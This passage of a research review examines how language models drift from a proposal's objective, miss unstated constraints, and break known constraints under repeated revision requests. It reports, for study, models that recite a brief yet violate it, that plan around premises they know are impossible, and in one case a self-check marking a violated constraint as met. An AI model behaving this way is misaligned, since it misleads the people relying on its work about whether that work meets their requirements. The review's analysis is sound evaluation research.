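The clearest case in public policy concerns the care of disabled elderly people in China. For *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) removed the policy recommendations from ten papers on social security and asked GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to write new ones. For each paper, three experts ranked the original recommendations and the two generated sets without knowing their source. They ranked DeepSeek-R1 first on nine papers and GPT-4o last on nine.

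The paper on disabled elderly people was the only one on which the human researchers came first. It examines how families support these relatives, including the difficulties that carers face. The researchers recommended paid care leave and insurance support for family carers. GPT-4o proposed easier access to subsidies for the elderly people themselves, wider pension coverage and publicity about filial piety. Ke and colleagues criticize GPT-4o for treating symptoms and leaving out the rest of the family. The target population included both the elderly people and their family carers, but GPT-4o's economic measures were aimed only at the elderly people. The mismatch is partial, because a subsidy for a disabled parent can also relieve the child who looks after them.

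In a winning proposal for a paper on why delivery riders do or don't join social insurance schemes, DeepSeek-R1 suggested a points system that would give people with good payment records priority for school places and public rental housing. Ke and colleagues count this as an innovation that could raise participation, but whether it fits the problem depends on why riders stay out. It might raise participation if riders can afford the contributions but choose not to pay. Riders who earn too little to contribute would fall further behind in the queues for schools and housing, and DeepSeek-R1's separate plan to reduce contributions for low earners would only partly protect them.

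Other policy studies cover related problems but don't document a mismatch. *Sci2Pol* (2025) compares model-written policy briefs with published ones and illustrates four kinds of weakness: lack of depth, invented facts, poor readability and advice that is hard to act on. A brief could avoid all four and still recommend something that doesn't address its problem. The example of shallow writing, a GPT-4o brief about a shortfall in plans to remove carbon dioxide from the air, omits figures for the shortfall. This makes the brief less useful, but it is still about the right problem.

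*AI-Driven Climate Policy Scenario Generation for Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025) warns that cultural and contextual biases could produce scenarios that don't match the region's climate and energy priorities. Such a mismatch would be objective drift in a scenario written to serve those priorities. But the warning is about a possible failure, and the study reports that all of its evaluators scored the generated answers above 70%.

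One medical research study counted errors in a narrower kind of document, the data management plan. The U.S. National Institutes of Health requires grant applicants to explain in this plan how they will store and share their data. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans*, Zeinali, O'Neil and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people, many of them data librarians, to review three plans each: one from a real grant proposal, one by GPT-4.1 and one by Meta's Llama 3.3. The reviewers flagged 48 errors in the GPT-4.1 plans, 147 in the human plans and 153 in the Llama plans.

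These counts have little bearing on whether a plan fits its project. Reviewers could flag a plan as inaccurate, incomplete, unclear, incoherent, badly written, contrary to the funder's policy or contrary to best practice, but they had no category for a plan that didn't suit the research. They could have described such a problem under "other," but they would have had trouble finding one without the full grant proposals. The models didn't have the proposals either and worked from a short description of the data, plus the type of consent if the study involved people. GPT-4.1's low error count therefore means that it wrote clear and fairly complete plans for the data described, whether or not those were the right data for the research.

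## Experiments on requirements that a goal leaves unstated

The tasks in case reports differ, and people can disagree about the right answers. A simple question that spread online in February 2026 avoids both problems. A user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots about a plan to wash a car at a car wash 50 meters away and asked whether to walk or drive, and all four recommended walking.

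Under Zave and Jackson's test, the requirement is a clean car, and the relevant domain fact is that a car wash can only clean cars that are there. Walking to the car wash leaves the car at home, so the requirement doesn't follow.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to models from all the major developers, and 42 of the 53 answered "walk." When he asked each model ten more times, five were right every time and 33 were never right. Most wrong answers cited the short distance, the fuel saved or the environment. The question is harder than it looks, since only 71.5% of 10,000 people given the same two options chose to drive.

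Some of the right answers rested on poor reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar at first correctly recommended driving, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten later runs it made the same argument but concluded each time that the person should walk.

The car wash question depends on a presence constraint, an unstated requirement that some object or person be where the action happens. The car must be at the car wash, and the target population must be in the data that a project learns from. In both cases the wrong option is obviously attractive, because the walk is short or the supply of posts is huge, but that doesn't affect whether the constraint is met. DeepSeek-V3 had more help because its own problem statement mentioned limited digital access, whereas the car wash question doesn't mention where the car is.

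### A constraint that shifts the answer without deciding it

To find out how much the car matters to the answer, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied seven open-weight models. Anyone can download and run such models, so researchers can read off the exact probability of each answer. The score they used is

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favors walking and a negative one favors driving. They varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense for short distances and driving for long ones.

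The car wash score fell gradually as the distance grew, much as the coffee shop score did, but from a lower starting point. The two curves had nearly the same shape in every model, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. If the need for the car had decided the answer, the car wash score would have been negative at every distance.

At 10 meters, the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was 8.4 for coffee, which makes walking about 4,400 times as probable as driving. For the car wash it was 4.9, or about 130 times as probable. The goal of washing a car therefore cut the odds of walking by a factor of about 33, but walking remained far more probable. The model still favored walking to the car wash at 1 kilometer, and favored driving only from 2 kilometers.

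Something similar may happen in proposals. A sentence about limited digital access could make a model less likely to suggest social media data without ruling it out. Whether the model suggests the data would then depend on how attractive they are in other ways.

One of the seven models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving for all six phrasings of the original question. Its score still fell with distance as usual. But it only weakly preferred walking even when the coffee shop was 10 meters away (s = 0.9), so an ordinary-sized shift was enough to produce the right answer. A tester who asked only about the car wash would have concluded that the model was reasoning about the car.

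A shift can also be large enough to work reliably. In a test where the cheaper venue couldn't provide the service the user needed, five of six models rejected that venue at every price. For car washes, the shift was usually too small to help the user.

The coffee shop is an imperfect comparison because its prompts don't mention a car. Part of the shift could come from the word "car" and not from any inference about where the car needs to be. The curves also show only how answers vary with the question, not what happens inside the model.

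In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of two open-weight models. It predicted whether a hidden constraint applied, with 94.5% accuracy for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then copied the internal state from a prompt that stated the constraint into a run on a prompt that didn't. This moved Qwen3-14B's score toward the right answer by 6.4, a very large change, but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B.

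They conclude that models have the relevant knowledge but don't reliably use it, which fits the New York case. The classifier's accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the classifier only had to distinguish two versions of a scenario and might have done so from their wording. The copying experiment is less open to other explanations, but it worked in only one of the two models.

### Which unstated requirements models miss

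Li and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 500 prompts about everyday decisions to test situations other than car washes. In 142 of the prompts, a tempting option violates an unstated constraint. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times. When a constraint applied, they were right 84.2% of the time on average. Presence constraints were by far the hardest.

| Type of constraint | Example of a violation | Mean accuracy |
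|---|---|---|
| Presence: the object must be at the destination | Walking to a car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural: a step or time window matters | Going to a store that is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope: the service must be on offer | Seeking a tire repair at a gas station | 83.9% |
| Capability: the means must be able to do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity: a precondition must hold | Driving on a flat tire | 93.3% |

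Presence was the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. Accuracy on it ranged from 29.4% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 60.6%. The mismatch in the New York proposal most resembles this type, but the benchmark contains no proposals, so the 61.5% figure doesn't measure how often proposals use data that leave people out.

Li and colleagues also wrote stronger and weaker versions of the tempting cue for 19 scenarios. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue and 84.3% with the weak one. In one scenario, the strong version puts the car wash 50 meters away and the weak version about 2 miles away. Most people would drive 2 miles even to buy a coffee, so a model could get the weak version right without considering where the car is.

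### Scoring questions in pairs

Accuracy on questions like these can't distinguish a model that accounts for the unstated requirement from one that tends to recommend driving regardless. For example, *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 brainteasers, including one about whether to walk or drive to the lot when returning a rental car. The best model scored 80.3% overall. A model that always recommends driving would answer the rental car question correctly.

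Asking whether to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card would expose such a model, since that errand doesn't require the car. Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of prompts on this principle. One prompt in each pair contains a hidden constraint, and a small edit removes it from the other. In one scenario, the edit changes "couch" to "lamp", which a person can carry.

They kept a scenario only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the right action for each of its two versions and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. The versions differ in length by a quarter of a word on average. Each of ten models then chose between two options seven times per prompt.

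Li and colleagues call their measure selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often a model chooses the action the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and p_R is how often it chooses the same action after the edit removes the constraint. A model that always gets both versions right has a selectivity of 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always drives has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0, and one that picks at random has 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

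GPT-5.4 chose the action the constraint requires in 91.6% of runs when the constraint applied and in 30.6% when it didn't. Its selectivity, the difference between these rates, was 0.610. It was correct in 69.4% of the runs where the constraint didn't apply, so its average accuracy across the two kinds of prompt was 80.5%. Testing only prompts where the constraint applied would have overstated its accuracy by 11 points.

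That overstatement equals half the difference between a model's two error rates. GPT-5.4 overlooked a real constraint 8.4% of the time and applied an absent one 30.6% of the time, so its overstatement is 11.1 percentage points. All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they overlooked real ones, so the usual kind of test overstates the performance of all ten.

| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | p_A on presence constraints |
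|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
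| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro exceeded the human raters' selectivity of 0.867, and it did so by less than the margin of error. The human figure is probably too high, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to discard scenarios that people disagreed on.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows why the pairs matter. It never missed a constraint that applied, so it ranks first on the usual measure, but it applied absent constraints often enough to rank fourth on selectivity. A proposal would make the equivalent mistake if it avoided social media even though the project was about people who use it constantly. This mismatch is probably less damaging than leaving out the people a project is for.

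The last column suggests that the original failure depends heavily on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were right on every presence item, while GPT-5.4 was right on them less than half the time, though it never missed any other type of constraint. But there are only 16 presence scenarios, and Li and colleagues label this breakdown exploratory. In the scenario about whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, models chose driving 46% of the time on average.

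The viral question may have entered the training data of newer models, which would improve their scores on it without improving their reasoning. If so, the effect has been uneven. Opper's *I want to wash my car* later polled 50 models, and 36 of the 49 votes were still for walking.

### Prompts that make a model state its goal first

If a model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it, a better prompt might help. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, running the car wash question 20 times with each. Without a system prompt, the model never answered correctly, and telling it to act as an expert advisor made no difference. Jo then added STAR, a framework from job interview coaching that has the model write down the situation, task, action and result before it answers. Accuracy rose to 85%.

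Supplying facts instead of structure helped much less. Accuracy was 30% with a user profile that included the car's model and its location in the driveway. Like the New York problem statement, the profile included the relevant fact but not the conclusion.

Jo attributes the success of STAR to the task line. The task was mainly about the car in all 17 correct runs, as in "Get your car to the car wash," and about the person in the three failures. This is suggestive, but the model wrote the task line and the answer in the same run, so if it was already likely to recommend driving, it might also have been more likely to mention the car.

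Stating the goal first can't be enough, because the New York proposal also began with its problem statement. If Jo's explanation is right, the wording of the goal matters more than its position. For example, "get the needs of offline residents into the data" includes the presence constraint that "understand residents' needs" leaves out. Nobody seems to have tested whether including the constraint in the goal works for proposals.

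The benefit also depended on the rest of the prompt. In a follow-up on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo found that the model answered correctly in all 100 runs when given a ten-line prompt with STAR. Jo then put the same framework inside the prompt of a real interview coaching app, which had more than 60 lines of instructions about style, length and the use of numbers. Accuracy fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another.

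Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics," which encourage a model to answer before it reasons. In one run the model began with "Short answer: Walk," worked through the framework, identified that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. This explanation is plausible, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many ways that Jo didn't test separately. The follow-up also had no condition without STAR, so the perfect score might be due as much to the newer model as to the framework.

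The follow-up is the more worrying of the two studies for proposals, because prompts for proposals tend to be long and full of format requirements. Its result fits Lalitha's prediction that such requirements make a document more likely to stop serving its purpose, but one question and one app are weak evidence.

Neither of Jo's experiments included a version of the question in which walking was right, so a prompt that made the model recommend driving every time would have looked like a complete success. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by testing three prompts on both versions in each of their 100 pairs. The first was an instruction to think step by step, the second to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and the third to break the goal into steps or resources. They tested each prompt on four models, making 12 comparisons that they had specified in advance.

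The only statistically reliable improvement came from asking DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal, which raised its selectivity by 0.041 from an already high 0.843. Six of the 12 estimates were negative. Having GPT-5.4 list necessary conditions barely reduced how often it missed real constraints and made it apply absent ones 4.9 percentage points more often.

All of GPT-5.4's misses were on presence constraints. Getting those right would have raised its p_A by 0.084, but each of the three prompts raised it by only 0.004, correcting about 5% of the failures it might have been expected to fix. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to p_A already being near the ceiling, which is true of the model's average but not of its score on presence constraints.

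Another prompt asked the model to imagine that the most important resource or place in the question was unavailable, and to check whether its answer would still work. This lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, almost entirely because the model began to apply constraints that weren't there. A reviewer who asks a model to look for flaws in a sound proposal might get a similar result.

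Combined scores can hide this kind of tradeoff. On the 500-prompt benchmark, asking Llama 4 Scout to list necessary conditions raised the share of prompts the model answered correctly all ten times from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on the prompts that contained a constraint, which the instruction was meant to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

Li, Krishnan and Padman report much greater harm from the same prompts, but their figures are doubtful. They estimate that step-by-step reasoning made GPT-5.4 apply absent constraints 47 percentage points more often. Li and colleagues, who recorded the model's choices directly, found an increase of 0.3 points. The 47-point estimate comes from an LLM judge that may have marked correct answers as wrong, and the same paper reports an accuracy below zero.

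None of this rules out STAR, because Li and colleagues didn't test it and left Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of their prompting experiments. STAR succeeded on one question, but whether it makes models more selective is unknown.

### Impossible tasks disguised as planning

Requests for plans are closer to proposals than a choice between walking and driving is. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,145 such requests, each combining realistic numbers with an impossible premise. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand by hand in an open funnel, carrying at most 8 kilograms per trip at 8 yuan a trip. The user wants the number of trips, the cost and a schedule. A model can correctly calculate 38 trips and a cost of 304 yuan, but the plan would fail because the sand would run out of the bottom of the funnel.

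A response passed if it identified the flaw and didn't plan around it. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30%. Missing prerequisites, such as a container that can hold sand, were the hardest type of flaw for seven models but the easiest for GPT-5.5.

Wu and colleagues rewrote and selected requests to make strong models fail, so their results are not estimates of how often models fail in ordinary use. They tried out candidate requests on four of the 12 models they later evaluated, including the top two.

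The more useful finding is that models often noticed the flaw and produced a plan anyway. Wu and colleagues counted this in 44% of responses from GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, though the exact figure is uncertain because the published rates for the model's different outcomes imply a total of about 107%. When the researchers took such cases from four models, removed the surrounding task, and asked only whether the impossible premise was realistic, the models rejected it more than 90% of the time.

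Telling GLM-5.1 to check whether the tools, materials and conditions met the task's real-world prerequisites raised its pass rate from 25.9% to 57.4%. Requiring it to give a verdict of "feasible" or "infeasible" before anything else raised the rate only to 43.8%. Wu and colleagues suspect that models sometimes wrote the verdict as a formality and then ignored it. The same could happen with a feasibility section in a proposal template.

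Every request in the benchmark contains a flaw, so a model that rejected all requests would get a perfect score. The improvements of 18 to 31 points could therefore come partly from a greater tendency to reject any plan, including good ones. Li and colleagues' results are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

### From a short choice to a long proposal

Most of this evidence comes from one- or two-sentence questions with two answer choices. A proposal writer has to come up with the options, can combine several data sources, and can be partly right. Applying the results to proposals is therefore an inference, and the failure could be rarer or more common there.

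This failure may be rarer in proposals, partly because they often state the relevant fact. When Li and colleagues added such a fact to their prompts, for example that the couch was far too heavy to carry, all ten models chose correctly at least 95% of the time. A problem statement that mentions limited digital access gives a model a similar clue.

But a clue is easier to use when it is close to the decision. The prompt in the couch example is a few sentences long, and the added clause bears directly on the choice. A proposal may mention digital access once, among many other facts, and the choice of data may come paragraphs later, after the model has committed to a software platform. Jo's parked car was also a stated fact, and the model still recommended walking in 14 of 20 runs.

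The everyday scenarios may also be easier to reason about. A car left in the driveway is a single visible object, and the whole plan fails without it. A project can still collect data, train a model or produce recommendations without residents, so nothing in the work itself would reveal that they were missing.

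## Experiments on repeated revision of a proposal

The car wash question ends after one answer, but people usually ask a model to revise a proposal several times, and a draft that fits its problem can drift away from it over those revisions. *Models Recall What They Violate* (Kruthof, 2026) measured this drift with DriftBench, a benchmark in which models develop research proposals over six turns of conversation. The paper is a corrected and retitled version of the study of revision that scored objective fidelity and constraint adherence.

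### The design of DriftBench

DriftBench contains 38 research briefs from 24 fields, including ecology, criminal justice and robotics. Each brief states an objective, five to eight hard constraints, and three to five "banned moves," tempting additions that the proposal must leave out. Seven models from five companies wrote proposals under four conditions:

- In the single-shot condition, the model writes the final proposal at once.
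- In the neutral condition, the model proposes an idea, the user replies "Continue." four times, and the model then writes the final proposal.
- In the pressure condition, the four middle messages ask for improvements instead.
- In the checkpointed condition, the user applies the same pressure but also sends the model back to the brief after the second and fourth turns.

Two runs for each combination of model, brief and condition would total 2,128, but twelve failed, leaving 2,116 scored runs. In every condition, the model had standing instructions to stay faithful to the brief, keep the design as simple as possible, and refuse any refinement that would violate a hard constraint.

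After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to reproduce the objective, constraints and banned moves. The original conversation continued without this exchange, so the question couldn't act as a reminder.

Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each scored all seven models in the single-shot and pressure conditions. In the other two conditions, only one judge scored each model. GPT-5.4 scored Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6 scored the rest.

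### One brief, turn by turn

The paper's appendix describes one run of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, under pressure. The question in the brief is whether vaccine hesitancy in US counties predicts the severity of measles outbreaks, measured as peak weekly cases per 100,000 residents. The hesitancy figures must come from a single existing survey, and the study must exclude counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. One banned move is to measure hesitancy from social media posts, which is similar to what DeepSeek-V3 proposed for New York.

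In its first answer, the model mistakenly set the population minimum at 1,000 instead of 10,000. A few tiny counties could then dominate the results, because one measles case in a county of 1,000 people is a weekly rate of 100 per 100,000, ten times the rate for one case in a county of 10,000.

The user then asked for a proposal that was "more novel and more publishable" but still feasible. The next three requests were for a clearer mechanism, one more component to make the evidence harder to criticize, and a tighter causal story. Over these turns, the model added a method for comparing counties over time, a test of whether other factors change the effect of hesitancy, a check against chance results, and a comparison of counties with high and low hesitancy.

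The final proposal still had a population minimum of 1,000, and its checklist marked the constraint as met. Yet one turn earlier, when Kruthof asked for the brief, the model had reproduced every item correctly, including the minimum of 10,000. The run counts as a failure under pressure even though the population error came before any pressure.

Opus gave the proposal 3 out of 4 for objective fidelity. The study was still about hesitancy and measles, but it now compared two groups of counties, whereas the brief specified an estimate across the full range of hesitancy. Opus also wrote that the chosen survey doesn't readily provide hesitancy figures for individual counties. If so, the plan has a failed data precondition, much like the New York proposal. The fidelity scale has no level for that fault because it only compares the proposal's question with the brief's.

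### Changes in fidelity, adherence and complexity

DriftBench's closest measure of objective drift is its objective fidelity score. A proposal gets 4 if it answers the original question directly and precisely, and 3 if it keeps the main variables but changes something such as the sample, timeline or scope. It gets 2 if it replaces a main variable, and 0 if it addresses a completely different question.

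Average fidelity fell from 3.99 in the single-shot condition to 3.64 under pressure in Opus's scores, and from about 3.93 to 3.56 in GPT-5.4's. In the neutral condition, no model's fidelity was more than about 0.03 below its single-shot score, so the content of the requests caused the drop, and the extra turns alone did almost no harm.

The table shows each model's average Opus scores for single-shot proposals, then for proposals under pressure. Higher fidelity and adherence scores are better, but a higher complexity score means more unnecessary material. The last two columns show the knows-but-violates rate under each judge.

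| Model | Objective fidelity | Constraint adherence | Complexity | Knows but violates (Opus) | Knows but violates (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.00 → 4.00 | 3.93 → 3.92 | 0.01 → 0.99 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.00 → 3.96 | 3.89 → 3.84 | 0.01 → 0.99 | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.00 → 3.92 | 3.92 → 3.75 | 0.03 → 1.20 | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.99 → 3.69 | 3.73 → 3.43 | 0.20 → 1.81 | 55.4% | 95.9% |
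| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.00 → 3.25 | 3.87 → 3.22 | 0.74 → 2.66 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.99 → 3.30 | 3.61 → 3.24 | 0.13 → 1.95 | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.96 → 3.37 | 3.41 → 2.71 | 0.01 → 1.93 | 93.4% | 96.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 0.75 points of fidelity, the most of any model, and GPT-5.4 lost none. If all of Sonnet's proposals had scored either 3 or 4, an average of 3.25 would mean that three quarters of them changed a secondary part of the study, which is frequent but mild drift. But the scale counts the sample as secondary, which suits a research question better than a public service. For the New York office, replacing offline residents with online ones would defeat the purpose of the project.

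Opus's scores for constraint adherence fell by an average of 0.32 points. GPT-5.4 scored the same runs about half a point lower in both conditions, so its scores fell by almost the same amount.

Complexity rose in every model. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini the rise was about one point, which on this scale means one unnecessary addition.

### What the knows-but-violates rate counts

A run under pressure counts toward the knows-but-violates rate if the model recalls at least 80% of the brief's constraints and banned moves after the fifth turn but its final proposal scores below 4 on adherence. Across models, the rate ranges from 7.9% to 93.4% with Opus as the judge and from 42.1% to 98.7% with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

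The judges disagree so much because the cutoff falls where the scores are most crowded. Opus gave 95.7% of the runs under pressure either a 3 or a 4, so a judge half a point stricter moves many of them across the cutoff. A score of 3 means the proposal violates no constraint but stretches one or handles it ambiguously. Of the runs that Opus's scores put in the knows-but-violates group, 91% scored 3, so "knows but stretches" would be a more accurate name for most of them.

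Clear violations were less common but also increased under pressure. They rose from 0.6% of single-shot proposals to 4.3% by Opus's scores, almost entirely because of Llama, and from 3.6% to 26.6% by GPT-5.4's. Human raters scored a sample of proposals at 3.69 for adherence in the single-shot condition and 2.59 under pressure. They found more violations than the judges did, so the true effect may be larger than either judge's scores suggest.

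The rate also includes failures that pressure didn't cause. Llama's was already 52.6% when the user only said "Continue." Sonnet's was 94.7% in the neutral condition with GPT-5.4 as the judge, so pressure could not raise it much further. Kruthof named Sonnet as the worst model in the first version of the paper, but has withdrawn that claim because it compared Sonnet's scores from the stricter judge with other models' scores from the more lenient one.

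Under pressure, proposals stretched or broke 25.7% of resource limits, such as budgets, but only 3.6% of prohibitions. For constraints on data sources, the kind most relevant to the New York case, the rate was 8.8% both under pressure and across all conditions, so there is no sign that pressure made violations more common. These comparisons are rough, because a language model assigned the categories and only seven of the 234 constraints are resource limits.

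### Possible explanations

Forgetting does not seem to be the explanation, because models recalled an average of 97.3% of the constraints and banned moves after the fifth turn. The longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the text the model could take in at once. The brief was therefore available, but these results don't show whether the model used it while writing. The experiments on everyday decisions found a similar gap between having a fact and acting on it.

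Under pressure, fidelity also dropped more when the brief was longer. A longer brief gives the model more to take into account, which may make each requirement harder to use even if the model can still recite it. The number of constraints made no detectable difference to the knows-but-violates rate, though it only ranged from five to eight per brief.

When Kruthof adjusted for the length of the final proposal, the estimated effect of pressure on adherence was still 0.32 points. Length could otherwise have explained the fall in adherence, since long proposals have more room for mistakes.

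Randomness in the models' word choices doesn't explain the failures either. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 1.0 to 0.7 raised Gemini Flash-Lite's knows-but-violates rate from 76.3% to 82.9%. If randomness caused the failures, the rate should have fallen.

The type of request did matter. In a follow-up, when the user asked for more rigor instead of more novelty, Flash-Lite's rate fell to 50.0%. Sonnet's stayed above 95%, and GPT-5.4's was 18.2%, though that is only 4 of 22 runs. Many of the planned runs failed, so the comparison is most reliable for Flash-Lite, which completed all 38 briefs.

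The remaining possible explanation is deference, in which a model gives the latest request more weight than the original brief. Kruthof argues that deference can't be the whole explanation, because identical requests produced very different rates in different models. But models could differ in how deferential they are. The neutral condition makes deference more plausible, since fidelity fell only when the user asked for something new. DriftBench can't separate deference from related causes, such as a general tendency to make proposals sound impressive.

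### When drift begins

Opus's scores for every turn of 38 conversations from each of GPT-5.4 and Gemini Flash-Lite show when the damage occurs. Flash-Lite's adherence fell by 0.39 points at the second turn and by only another 0.05 over the next three. Its fidelity also fell most at the second turn, by 0.47 points, which was about 69% of its total loss by turn five. GPT-5.4's adherence barely changed. Both models' proposals kept getting more complex after the second turn.

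The user asks for novelty in the second turn. Because the requests always came in the same order, the sudden drop could be caused by the request for novelty or by the first revision, whatever its content. Repeating the experiment with the requests shuffled would show which.

Even the first draft often had problems. Opus scored 42.1% of Flash-Lite's first drafts below 4 on adherence, compared with 78.9% after the second turn. Someone who only compares the last revision with the first draft would miss errors already in that draft.

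### What reminders achieved

Results in the checkpointed condition were better for objective fidelity than for constraints. GPT-5.4 scored Sonnet's fidelity at 3.16 under plain pressure and 3.89 with the reminders, level with Sonnet's single-shot score. Flash-Lite's rose only from 3.30 to 3.49, recovering a little over a quarter of what it had lost, and Llama's rose by 0.12.

Sonnet's recovery is hard to reconcile with the average complexity score of 3.88 that the same judge gave the same proposals. In the rubric, a 4 for complexity means that the original objective has become a minor element of a different study, whereas a 4 for fidelity means that the proposal answers that objective directly. A proposal can't fit both descriptions, so GPT-5.4 can't have been applying the two scales as written.

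With reminders, the knows-but-violates rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen and from 98.7% to 86.8% for Sonnet, but hardly changed for Llama, Flash-Lite or Gemini Pro. An output limit had cut off many of Sonnet's final proposals. Among its complete proposals, the rate was 100% without reminders and 55% with them, but there were only 26 and 20 of these, respectively.

Kruthof also tried more specific reminders. A second model checked each draft and, when it found a clear violation, sent a warning that named the constraint. The warnings cut Flash-Lite's rate from 76.3% to 50.0% but made no detectable difference for Sonnet, Llama or Qwen.

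Having a smaller model write its own reminder can backfire. *StateWise* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B followed 88.7% of its current constraints on the first turn of a conversation and 65.3% on the eighth. When told to list the constraints before each answer, it followed fewer of them, and only 0.3% of its lists were completely right. The DriftBench models could recite their briefs almost perfectly, so they were failing for a different reason.

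### When requirements arrive one at a time

In DriftBench, the model has the whole brief from the start, but real clients often mention requirements as they think of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how this gradual disclosure affects models by splitting ordinary tasks into pieces and giving models one piece per turn.

In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, because he gains only 12 an hour. A model that answers before it is given the melting rate will answer three hours, and it may then keep that answer.

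Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was an average of 39% lower when models got a task one piece at a time than when they got it all at once. It hardly dropped when they got all the pieces together in a single list, so splitting the task had lost little information. Laban and colleagues found that models answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on their own earlier attempts. The models' best attempts were only somewhat worse when the task came one piece at a time, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled.

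Something similar could happen to a proposal. If the New York office didn't mention until its third message that many residents are offline, the model might already have designed a social media platform and would then have to abandon it. This is an inference, since none of the six tasks involved writing a proposal.

Repeating the requirements helped about as unevenly as it did in DriftBench. GPT-4o scored 93.0% with full instructions and 59.1% when they were split across turns. Adding a summary of all the requirements at the end raised the lower score to 76.6%, recovering about half of the loss. Repeating the earlier pieces at every turn raised it only to 65.3%.

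The problem persists in newer models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 414 tasks. Average accuracy was 91.7% when one message contained the whole task and 55.4% when the task arrived over several turns. The gap varied by subject. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 97% to 88% on programming tasks but from 94% to 42% on database queries. Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on the split database queries, which suggests that some of those tasks had become unsolvable or hard to score, whatever the model.

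Researchers disagree about whether this is a failure of ability. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes it to models misreading what users mean, and reports that rewriting the user's messages before they are passed to the model recovers much of the lost performance. If that is right, a clear restatement of the brief should work better than a reminder to reread it, but DriftBench didn't compare the two.

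### Whether drift levels off

DriftBench conversations last six turns, but work on a proposal can take far more. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) argues that drift settles at a stable level. In one of its tests, models repeatedly rewrote a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user made conflicting requests, such as for a personal anecdote.

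They measured how far each model's word probabilities diverged from those of a stronger model, GPT-4.1, and then fitted a line:

change by the next turn = a + b × current divergence

If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below. The expected change is zero at −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so −a/b was about 20.4.

Dongre and colleagues take the negative slopes as evidence of a force pulling models back toward their goal. But values that vary randomly around a fixed average would also produce a negative slope, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one. The slope b would then be close to −1, and for the larger Llama 3.1 70B it was −1.05. The data do support the weaker claim that divergence stopped growing within eight turns.

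Reminders had mixed results. They lowered the balance point for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6, but it rose for Llama 3.1 70B from 14.8 to 15.7. In a separate test with simulated customers, an LLM judge scored all three models about 0.5 to 0.75 points higher on a five-point scale when they received reminders.

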